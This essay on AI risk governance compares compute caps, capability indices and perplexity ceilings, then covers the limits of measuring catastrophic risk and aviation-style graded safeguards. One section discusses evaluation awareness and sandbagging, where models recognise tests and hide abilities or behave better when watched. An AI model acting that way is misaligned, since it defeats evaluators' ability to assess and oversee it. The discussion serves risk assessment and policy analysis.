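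Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They accept that the boundary will be imprecise, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. If the boundary proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both.

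That preference makes sense for a slowdown, but any safety research that counts as capabilities research has to compete for the same 15%. A company under commercial pressure may well cut the safety research first.

Evan Hubinger has argued instead for stopping companies from using their newest models internally. One way to do this is a lag, which would let a company use a model for its AI research only once the model is a certain number of months old. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A lag is also measured in months, which cannot be meaningfully summed across companies. A lag would still require audits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that to check almost any restriction on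 AI research, auditors must know how companies use their compute, because someone has to confirm that the forbidden work isn't happening on other chips.

### Capability indices

Another approach is to measure the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its statistical method places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Outsiders can run many of the tests on any model they can use.

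The scores can rank models but cannot be added together. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of a point depends on the statisticians' assumptions. Two models that each score 75 are not equivalent to one that scores 150, so it makes no sense to give an industry 1,000 points to divide.

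A general score also tracks danger only loosely. A model could gain points by improving at school mathematics, or keep the same score while becoming much better at virology. Companies can train their models for the tests, or avoid doing so if a high score brings restrictions.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which depends less on the choice of tests. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Log-perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score for "chocolate" is the negative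 natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Log-perplexity is the average of these scores over all the tokens. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that training better predictors is the key to progress in AI, and that developers should use this number to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the decline at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.1 takes about four and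 a half years at the older rate and about eight months at the newer one.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Stanciuc notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed the idea.

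Such a limit applies the same ceiling to every model and does not divide a total, so fifty models at the ceiling would comply as fully as one. Most of the debate since has been about whether the ceiling would even achieve its intended purpose.

**Tokenisation.** Companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token and would make its models seem closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two invented models read the same 1,000-word text. Model A splits it into 1,300 tokens and averages 0.90 per token, while Model B splits it into 1,700 and averages 0.70:

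Model A: 1,300 × 0.90 = 1,170

Model B: 1,700 × 0.70 = 1,190

Model B would exceed a limit of 0.75 per token, and Model A would be well below it. Yet Model A is only a slightly better predictor, with a total surprise of 1,170 against 1,190. Dividing by words instead of tokens gives a fair comparison, 1.17 against 1.19.

Three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic. Ivanov made a similar adjustment for 19 openly available models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, discussed below. But the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI uses its own code, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves cannot be compared because each company uses its own data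 and units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*), so this problem looks solvable.

A company under a ceiling has an incentive to game the measure by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a model that never produces the letter Z assigns that letter zero probability, so the model's perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect people to notice anything so blatant, but preventing subtler cases would require either good faith or technically skilled auditors. Davidmanheim accepts that this kind of sabotage is easy but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

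Scores can also mislead without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity mixes up how often a model is right with how confident it is. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident gets a log-perplexity of 0.50 under the paper's formula. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident gets a worse score, 0.70, because each confident mistake raises the score so much. The more accurate model therefore looks weaker, and a ceiling based on this score would restrict it less.

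**Post-training.** Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, before the company teaches it to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Much of that later work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

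Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a ceiling would miss. He used the 19 models to predict the Epoch index from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%

The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models, a perplexity ceiling would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since a ceiling would give companies a reason to put more effort into post-training.

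Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Lorica picks out two concerns from the reply. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, which could produce a sudden jump in ability if the limit were later relaxed.

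Pachocki himself raised four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list: comparing companies, the gap between perplexity and tests that people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, mainly because an incomplete standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it later. That seems reasonable if the aim is to gain time.

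### Counting models, developers or deployments

With any of these units, the regulator must also decide what counts as one source. Suppose a company replaces one large general model with four specialised ones that together use the same compute:

| | One general model | Four specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
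| Models above a 10²⁶ threshold | 1 | 0 |
| Total permitted risk at 0.1% per model | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Sum of invented index scores | 140 | 4 × 125 = 500 |

The split leaves total compute unchanged. A threshold for each model no longer applies, and if each model gets a fixed risk allowance, the total allowance quadruples. The index sum more than triples, even though each new model is weaker than the old one.

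Counting by developer avoids this problem, because a company keeps a single share however many models it makes. The rules would have to treat subsidiaries as part of their parent, or companies could gain shares by splitting themselves up. They would also have to settle what happens when companies merge.

A deployment is one setting in which people use a model, such as a public chatbot or a bank's internal assistant. Counting by deployment fits misuse best, since access and safeguards differ between settings. But a popular model may have thousands of deployments, and some dangers, such as theft of the model before its release, do not belong to any one of them. The regulator would count the same theft thousands of times if it added that risk to every deployment, and would omit the risk from the total if it added it to none.

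### Activity and risk

Of the six candidate units, only the probability of catastrophe and expected deaths measure risk. Compute and the percentage spent on capabilities research measure activity. Capability indices and log-perplexity measure what that activity produces. They are closer to risk but leave out who can use a model and how well its developer protects it.

The ozone treaty also limits an activity, the making and trading of chemicals. This works because scientists can estimate how much ozone a tonne of each chemical destroys, and a tonne of CFC-11 does not become more destructive as manufacturers get better at making it. AI has no similar rate for converting activity into harm. The revoked US order came closest by setting its threshold for biological data a thousand times lower than its general one, as if each operation on such data counted for a thousand ordinary ones. But the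 order included no estimate of harm to support that ratio.

Without a conversion rate, equal amounts of activity can carry very different risks. Moving compute from a coding model to a virology model leaves the total unchanged but could greatly increase the danger. Two companies that train with the same compute use up the same amount of their shares, even if one spends heavily on security and the other spends nothing, so the limit gives neither a reason to invest in safeguards.

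These are smaller problems for the people proposing the caps, because most of them want a delay. Lifland defines pacing as postponing the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability, and limits on activity can do that even if nobody knows the probability of disaster. A total risk limit requires an estimate of that probability. An auditor could confirm that every company had kept to 15% without knowing whether the remaining risk was 0.1% or 10% a year.

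## Why catastrophic AI rates cannot be measured directly

To check whether a company is within a 0.2% share, a regulator needs a figure for the risk the company poses. Engineers get such figures in three ways. They can observe a rate in service, for example by dividing crashes by hours flown. They can calculate a rate from component data, as aircraft designers do when they combine the failure rates of a pump and a valve. Or they can ask experts to estimate a probability.

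Nearly all the numbers available for catastrophic AI risk are expert judgements. A regulator can inspect the counts behind observed and built-up rates. An expert's probability may be well reasoned, but a regulator who doubts it can do little except ask another expert.

### The zero-failure rule

With no AI catastrophes to count, the best evidence that experience can offer is a long run of trials without one. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true probability is at most p, a regulator needs a run so long that it would happen no more than 5% of the time if the probability were p:

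(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet that flies 50 million hours in its lifetime would provide a sixtieth of that.

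For a limit of 0.1% per AI model, the rule requires about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe. If companies had released 100 comparable models safely, that record would show only that the risk per model was below about 3%. One catastrophe among the deployments would raise the required number to about 4,700.

Yearly shares are even harder to check. One company would need 1,500 years without a catastrophe to demonstrate a risk below 0.2% a year. Five companies could do so in 300 years by pooling their records, but only if the regulator assumes that they all pose the same risk, which is what it wanted to find out. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but each new model differs from the last.

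### Why software is harder than hardware

Aircraft engineers can avoid waiting 342,000 years by testing the parts separately. In the FAA's example, two independent failures together cause a catastrophe. Airlines can supply the roughly 3,000 clean inspections that would support the 1 in 1,000 figure for the hidden failure, and the 3 million failure-free hours that would support the one-in-a-million hourly rate for the other.

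This works for hardware because physical parts wear out, crack and corrode, and manufacturers can record how often. Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software has no such data. A fault in a program is present from the start and stays until someone removes it. The program fails when it receives an input that triggers the fault, so engineers have to run it on realistic inputs and wait for it to fail.

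Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

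They also tried extrapolating from bug fixes. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In their example, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe in those odds before the test begins.

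A developer's good record doesn't establish that the risk of catastrophe is very low either. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For an AI company with ten safe releases, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of disaster on the eleventh. The company would need 998 safe releases to reduce that chance to 0.1%. Most people would think the eleventh release much safer than the formula implies, but their extra confidence would come from what they already believed about AI rather than from the ten releases.

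In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but the doubt was now whether the test set-up mimicked real use and could tell right answers from wrong ones. AI companies have the same difficulty. They can send a model millions of prompts and measure how often it gives dangerous instructions, but they cannot measure how often such instructions lead to a catastrophe, however many prompts they send.

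### Estimating the rates with experts

To get from a model's abilities to real-world harm, researchers have turned to scenarios and expert judgement. SaferAI, a research organisation, published the most detailed method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a type of attack with four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

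In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, causing $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the total would rise fivefold, to about $101 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if every factor is estimated at half its true value, the estimated total will be one-sixteenth of the true total.

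The researchers split the chance of success into steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it. They first estimate each factor without AI, using incident reports and other historical data. To test this stage, they asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and estimates for attacks without AI, for which some historical data exist.

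Next, they link the factors to benchmark scores. They show experts a test task and ask how likely an attacker with full access to an AI would be to complete a given step if that task were the hardest the AI could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. A computer draws thousands of samples from the resulting ranges and combines them into a distribution for the yearly damage.

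Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts.

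In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. The estimated damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those used for the no-AI case, which lowered the average. The apparent fall may therefore be due as much to the estimation method as to AI.

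The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was one third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers checked whether each expert reported more uncertainty when their guesses were further from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts probably misjudged how much they knew.

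On the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare human and simulated experts directly. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' quantities were up to 70% lower. When these values were multiplied in the model, the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. A regulator could then face one estimate of 0.1% a year and another of 1%.

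Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also have no figure for total cyber risk, because each scenario had to be narrow enough for people to estimate. They chose nine of the 560 possible combinations of the attackers, targets and methods they listed.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows techniques from industries such as nuclear power. Assessors multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. They then place the result in a band that spans orders of magnitude, which reflects the uncertainty better but is hard to compare with a share. If the band runs from 0.1% to 1%, for instance, they can't tell whether a company is within a 0.2% share.

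Some methods draw on evidence from outside AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a proposal to fill gaps with "lookalike distributions" from other fields, and work by Righetti that combines historical studies with expert forecasts to estimate the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of how much a disaster would cost, but not of how likely it is, because the exercise assumes that the disaster happens.

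The lack of biological attacks in recent years does limit how high their rate could be, but only loosely. Twenty years without an attack would show only that the yearly probability was below about 14%. Cybercrime is common enough to provide a better test. One of SaferAI's scenarios predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws, each gang will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's files. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

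A risk model that predicts ordinary ransomware well could still be wrong about a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues ask experts about average damage, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the total if a few extreme events cause much of the harm. For loss of control, Ziosi and colleagues find no relevant historical data.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean test run is evidence about real use only if the system would behave the same way in both. Engineers already worry about this with ordinary software, because a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the task looks artificial, and act differently. This is called evaluation awareness.

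A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave well during the test and worse after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists the concealment of dangerous capabilities among the features that set AI apart from other high-risk industries.

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour. The zero-failure rule would normally put the rate below 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in use, only the other 300 count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to 1%. If it recognised them all, the testers have learned nothing about how it behaves in use. They also don't know what percentage it recognised, and they can't find out by running more trials of the same sort.

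Sandbagging would also affect the expert estimates, because they start from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues warn of a "massive common cause of underestimation" that would bias every scenario, so averaging over more scenarios or experts would not remove the bias. They expect the chance that an AI is hiding its abilities to matter more than any other number in the risk models.

Testers can make the same mistake even when the model isn't deceiving them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluations may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have in use. Developers can correct for that by testing harder, but this is less likely to help if the model is deliberately holding back.

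### Attackers who adapt

The zero-failure rule also requires the probability of failure to stay the same from trial to trial. That is reasonable for a corroding pipe but not for a system under attack, because attackers search for whatever works and reuse it. If a chatbot's safeguards fail on one in a million randomly chosen prompts, an attacker who finds one of those prompts can share it, and the failure rate for everyone who has it may be close to 100%.

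Criminals also change their methods, so old data lose value. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for encrypting victims' files as well as stealing them, but now increasingly just steals them. Murray and colleagues say that data more than a year old may not reflect current conditions, and that analysts will have to keep updating and replacing their models. Their method also treats the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, although more people may try an attack once AI makes it easier.

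Defenders adapt too, but the cyber study leaves out new defences on the expectation that attackers will adopt AI faster. It also assumes that attackers can get around a model's safeguards. Both choices tend to make the estimates too high, while sandbagging and neglected extreme events would make them too low. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

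### Is a ranking enough?

Supporters of quantitative models reply that rough numbers are still useful. With a published estimate, critics can see which assumption they reject. It is also much easier to tell whether a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage was wrong than whether a forecast of "significant" harm was. Murray and colleagues think their results can already help people decide which risks to tackle first.

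Littlewood and Strigini defended the use of probabilities against engineers who thought they tempted people to delude themselves. They argued that one benefit of the method is that it can show, before anyone uses a system, that there is little reason for confidence in it. Society may then accept a looser limit, but it will know that this is a political decision about acceptable risk.

These are good reasons to make the estimates. Enforcing a share asks more of them, because the regulator has to know whether a company is above or below a line. Suppose three companies each have a share of 0.3% a year, for a total limit of 0.9%, and experts estimate their risks as follows:

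| | Experts' estimate | True risk if the estimates are ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Company B | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Company C | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sum | 0.17% | 1.7% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so the regulator would be right to inspect Company C first. But the regulator can't tell from the ranking whether the companies comply. On the experts' figures, all three do; if the true risks are ten times higher, two exceed their shares and the total is nearly twice the limit.

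Even the ranking is not fully reliable. The simulated experts sometimes assigned less risk to an AI that could do both the easier and the harder tasks than to one that could do only the easier ones. If Company C's model hid its abilities and the others did not, C might appear the safest of the three.

The regulator could add a safety margin by requiring estimates to be at most a tenth of the share, which only Company A would meet. But a factor of ten may not be enough, because the figure comes from comparing human and simulated experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends safety margins, but warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest only "a very broad plausible range". If the true risk could be a thousand times the estimate, a company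 would need an estimate of 0.0003% or lower to be confident of meeting its 0.3% share.

Another option is a rule under which a company complies if an appointed panel of experts estimates its risk at below 0.3%. A regulator could enforce that, and a company would know whether it had passed. But the choice of panel could decide the outcome, which would give companies a strong reason to lobby over its members and assumptions. Even if every company satisfied the panel, the regulator would still have no measurement of whether the total risk was within the limit.

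## Assigning required safeguards in place of numerical shares

A regulator that cannot measure a company's risk can still require specific safeguards. It grades each hazard source by how severe the resulting harm could be, then prescribes design features, tests and checks for each grade. Because the rules don't set a failure rate, nobody has to measure one. Aviation regulators already use this method for airliner parts whose failure rates they can't estimate.

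### Where the FAA gave up on probabilities

The one-in-a-billion limit does not apply to escape slides or emergency lights. The FAA explains that too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities, and that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show compliance. It requires particular design features or "specific reliability demonstrations" instead.

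US regulations require slides to deploy five times in a row without a failure. If one fails, the manufacturer must correct the cause and restart the series. The test is a very poor measure of reliability, since a slide that failed 45% of the time would still pass about once in twenty attempts. But it can expose a bad design, and it gives a result that the manufacturer and the regulator can't dispute.

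The FAA treats some brake failures in a similar way. It considers their frequency and outcome "indeterminate" because so much depends on the runway, the weather and the moment of failure. A separate rule therefore requires that a single failure in the brake system no more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop under braking. The rules also require designers to assume that a spinning engine disc may break apart, and to limit the damage to the rest of the aircraft.

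The FAA defends the evacuation exemption partly by saying that it has traditionally found the approach acceptable. That is a reasonable defence for a few items on an aircraft whose other systems have numerical limits, but a regulator that used the method for frontier AI would exempt nearly everything from such limits.

### Software levels A to E

Software is the main part of an airliner that has no failure rate. DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts, assigns each piece of software an assurance level based on the worst failure condition that an error in it could cause or contribute to. The level determines how strict the design and checking work must be.

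| Worst effect of an error | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 |

An objective is something the developers must show evidence for, such as their code tracing back to written requirements. At higher levels, the testing is stricter and someone other than the author must do more of the checks.

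Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the program, and one test with both conditions true does that here. Level B also requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes a second test. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

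DO-178C warns that a software level is not a failure rate. An engineer calculating the probability of a failure condition can't assign a program a failure probability of one in a billion just because its developers met all 71 objectives. Engineers include the hardware in the calculation and address the software separately through its level.

### Splitting a level between independent elements

Engineers can divide a level among several parts, much as they divide a probability. The rules are in ARP4754, guidelines from the engineering society SAE for developing aircraft systems.

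Suppose one computer moves the surfaces on an aircraft's tail, and a second computer of a different design watches the first and disconnects it if it gives a dangerous command. A catastrophe then requires both to go wrong. If a single computer did the whole job, it would need level A. With two independent ones, the guidelines allow either of these splits:

A → A + C

A → B + B

They don't allow C + C. Each computer must also meet whatever level its own errors would require. If the second computer could cause a hazardous failure condition by disconnecting the first at the wrong moment, it needs at least level B, so the first split would become A + B.

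ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, has four levels, but D is the strictest and A the loosest. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. Suppose engineers rate sudden full braking on a motorway as D, and a brake controller and an independent monitor would both have to fail to cause it. The standard allows three splits:

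D → C + A

D → B + B

D → D + ordinary quality management

The standard doesn't convert these levels into probabilities of failure. Each split does add up to 4, like a budget, if A to D count as 1 to 4 and ordinary quality management as 0. Adding levels would be equivalent to multiplying independent probabilities if each step up meant a tenfold lower chance of failure. The standard does set numerical targets for random hardware faults in the most critical systems, but splitting a level doesn't change them.

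Under these rules, engineers apportion one requirement on the whole system among its parts without using numerical rates. This is valid only if the parts are independent. If the monitor and the controller run the same code, or their programmers worked from the same mistaken specification, both can fail together, and two B-level computers may be no better than one. ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to analyze shared causes of failure before dividing the requirement, and they must still test the assembled system to the original level.

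AI developers also combine safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists several layers that OpenAI used when it released GPT-5: training the model to refuse or answer safely, classifiers that monitor its use in real time, action against users' accounts, and identifiers for customers who reach the model through other software. To get credit for them under a rule like ARP4754's, OpenAI would have to show that one trick could not defeat several of them. That seems achievable for some pairs, since checking a customer's identity, for example, does not depend on the model's judgement. It would be harder for refusal training and a classifier if the company trained both on the same examples of dangerous requests, because a request unlike those examples might get past both.

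### Graded safeguards for AI

Capability thresholds already work somewhat like software levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach, has two grades. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model is "High" for biological and chemical risk if it meaningfully helps novices make known threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process without people. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High.

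Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is also built on capability levels. Google assesses what a model could do without mitigations. If the assessment counted safeguards, a well-protected model would be assigned a low level, and its developer could then argue that the protection was unnecessary.

Unlike software levels, these grades differ between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, current in December 2025, defined its higher threshold for such weapons by how much a model would help a moderately resourced state programme. OpenAI's Critical grade is defined in terms of individual experts and full automation. A model could therefore reach the top grade at one company and not at the other. Three of the twelve companies in the survey (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) prescribe safeguards but have no capability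 thresholds of this kind.

The required safeguards are also less definite than the objectives in DO-178C. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Google's framework referred to RAND's security levels, which rank defences by how capable an attacker they can withstand, but didn't specify the measures for each level. Google expected those measures to "evolve substantially". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that companies tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of naming them in advance. An inspector can't check safeguards that a company hasn't chosen yet, though the lack of detail is understandable in a young field.

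The EU code of practice requires companies that sign it to sort risks into tiers but lets each company define its own. For each systemic risk, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, so the company has to consider the next tier before its model reaches it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and it also leaves the definitions to them.

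*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have the government define the grades. It says AI has "no common measuring stick". The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards as developers build each model.

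The proposal borrows from two existing scales. The Department of Energy puts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, mainly by comparing the amount of each radioactive material on site with a published threshold. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 4 is for pathogens such as the Marburg virus, which are often fatal and hard to treat. Staff at that level wear air-supplied suits or handle the pathogens inside sealed cabinets.

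Both scales apply to things that specialists can identify. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a microbiologist can tell which virus is in a flask. An AI examiner, however, would have to infer a model's hazard level from tests of its abilities. Six months is enough time to write down a set of levels, but probably not to make those tests reliable.

### Does a grade correspond to a risk?

One objection is that nobody knows how much risk remains once a source has the safeguards for its grade. This objection also applies to aviation's software levels. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failure conditions is a hundred times stricter than its limit for hazardous ones, yet level A software has only two more objectives than level B, along with stricter testing and more independent checks. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes a program a hundred times less likely to fail, and by Butler and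 Finelli's calculations, nobody could show it by running the program.

Defenders of the levels can cite the record of airliners, which have flown with software developed this way since the 1980s. Code that departed from its requirements has caused very few crashes. As with the one-in-a-billion limit, this record is better evidence for aviation's rules as a whole than for any one level, and AI's grades have no comparable record.

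A grade can also fail because someone assigned it wrongly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software was doing what its designers had specified, but Boeing had classed its unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. After the crashes, Congress passed a law calling for emphasis on clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which the FAA carried out in its 2024 guidance.

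Misgrading is likely to be a bigger problem for AI. If a model hides an ability or testers fail to bring it out, the developer may install every safeguard required for a grade that is too low.

Even when the grade is right, companies have not defined how much risk their safeguards should leave. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that its safeguards were meant to bring risk down to "acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores every company below 25% on stating what level of risk it would accept. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the definition of harms and acceptable risks first among ten regulatory gaps. METR (2025) offers developers a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU code, but says it does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable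 levels.

One remedy is to make the developer argue for each system individually. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. A developer might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's process includes reviewing a safety case before deployment. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers publish a safety framework, a report with each major release, and a risk report at least every six months.

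A safety case is better than a grade alone because a critic can challenge the step that connects the safeguards to the harm. But reviewers still have to decide what "acceptably safe" means, and an argument that the model lacks an ability is only as reliable as the tests that support it.

Supporters of graded safeguards can also reply that a numerical share would do no better. If nobody can measure the risk, a limit of 0.2% does not ensure that the risk is below 0.2%. An inspector can at least check whether a required safeguard exists and works in a test. This seems to be the best reason for using grades, though it supports them as enforceable rules rather than as a way to keep total risk within a limit.

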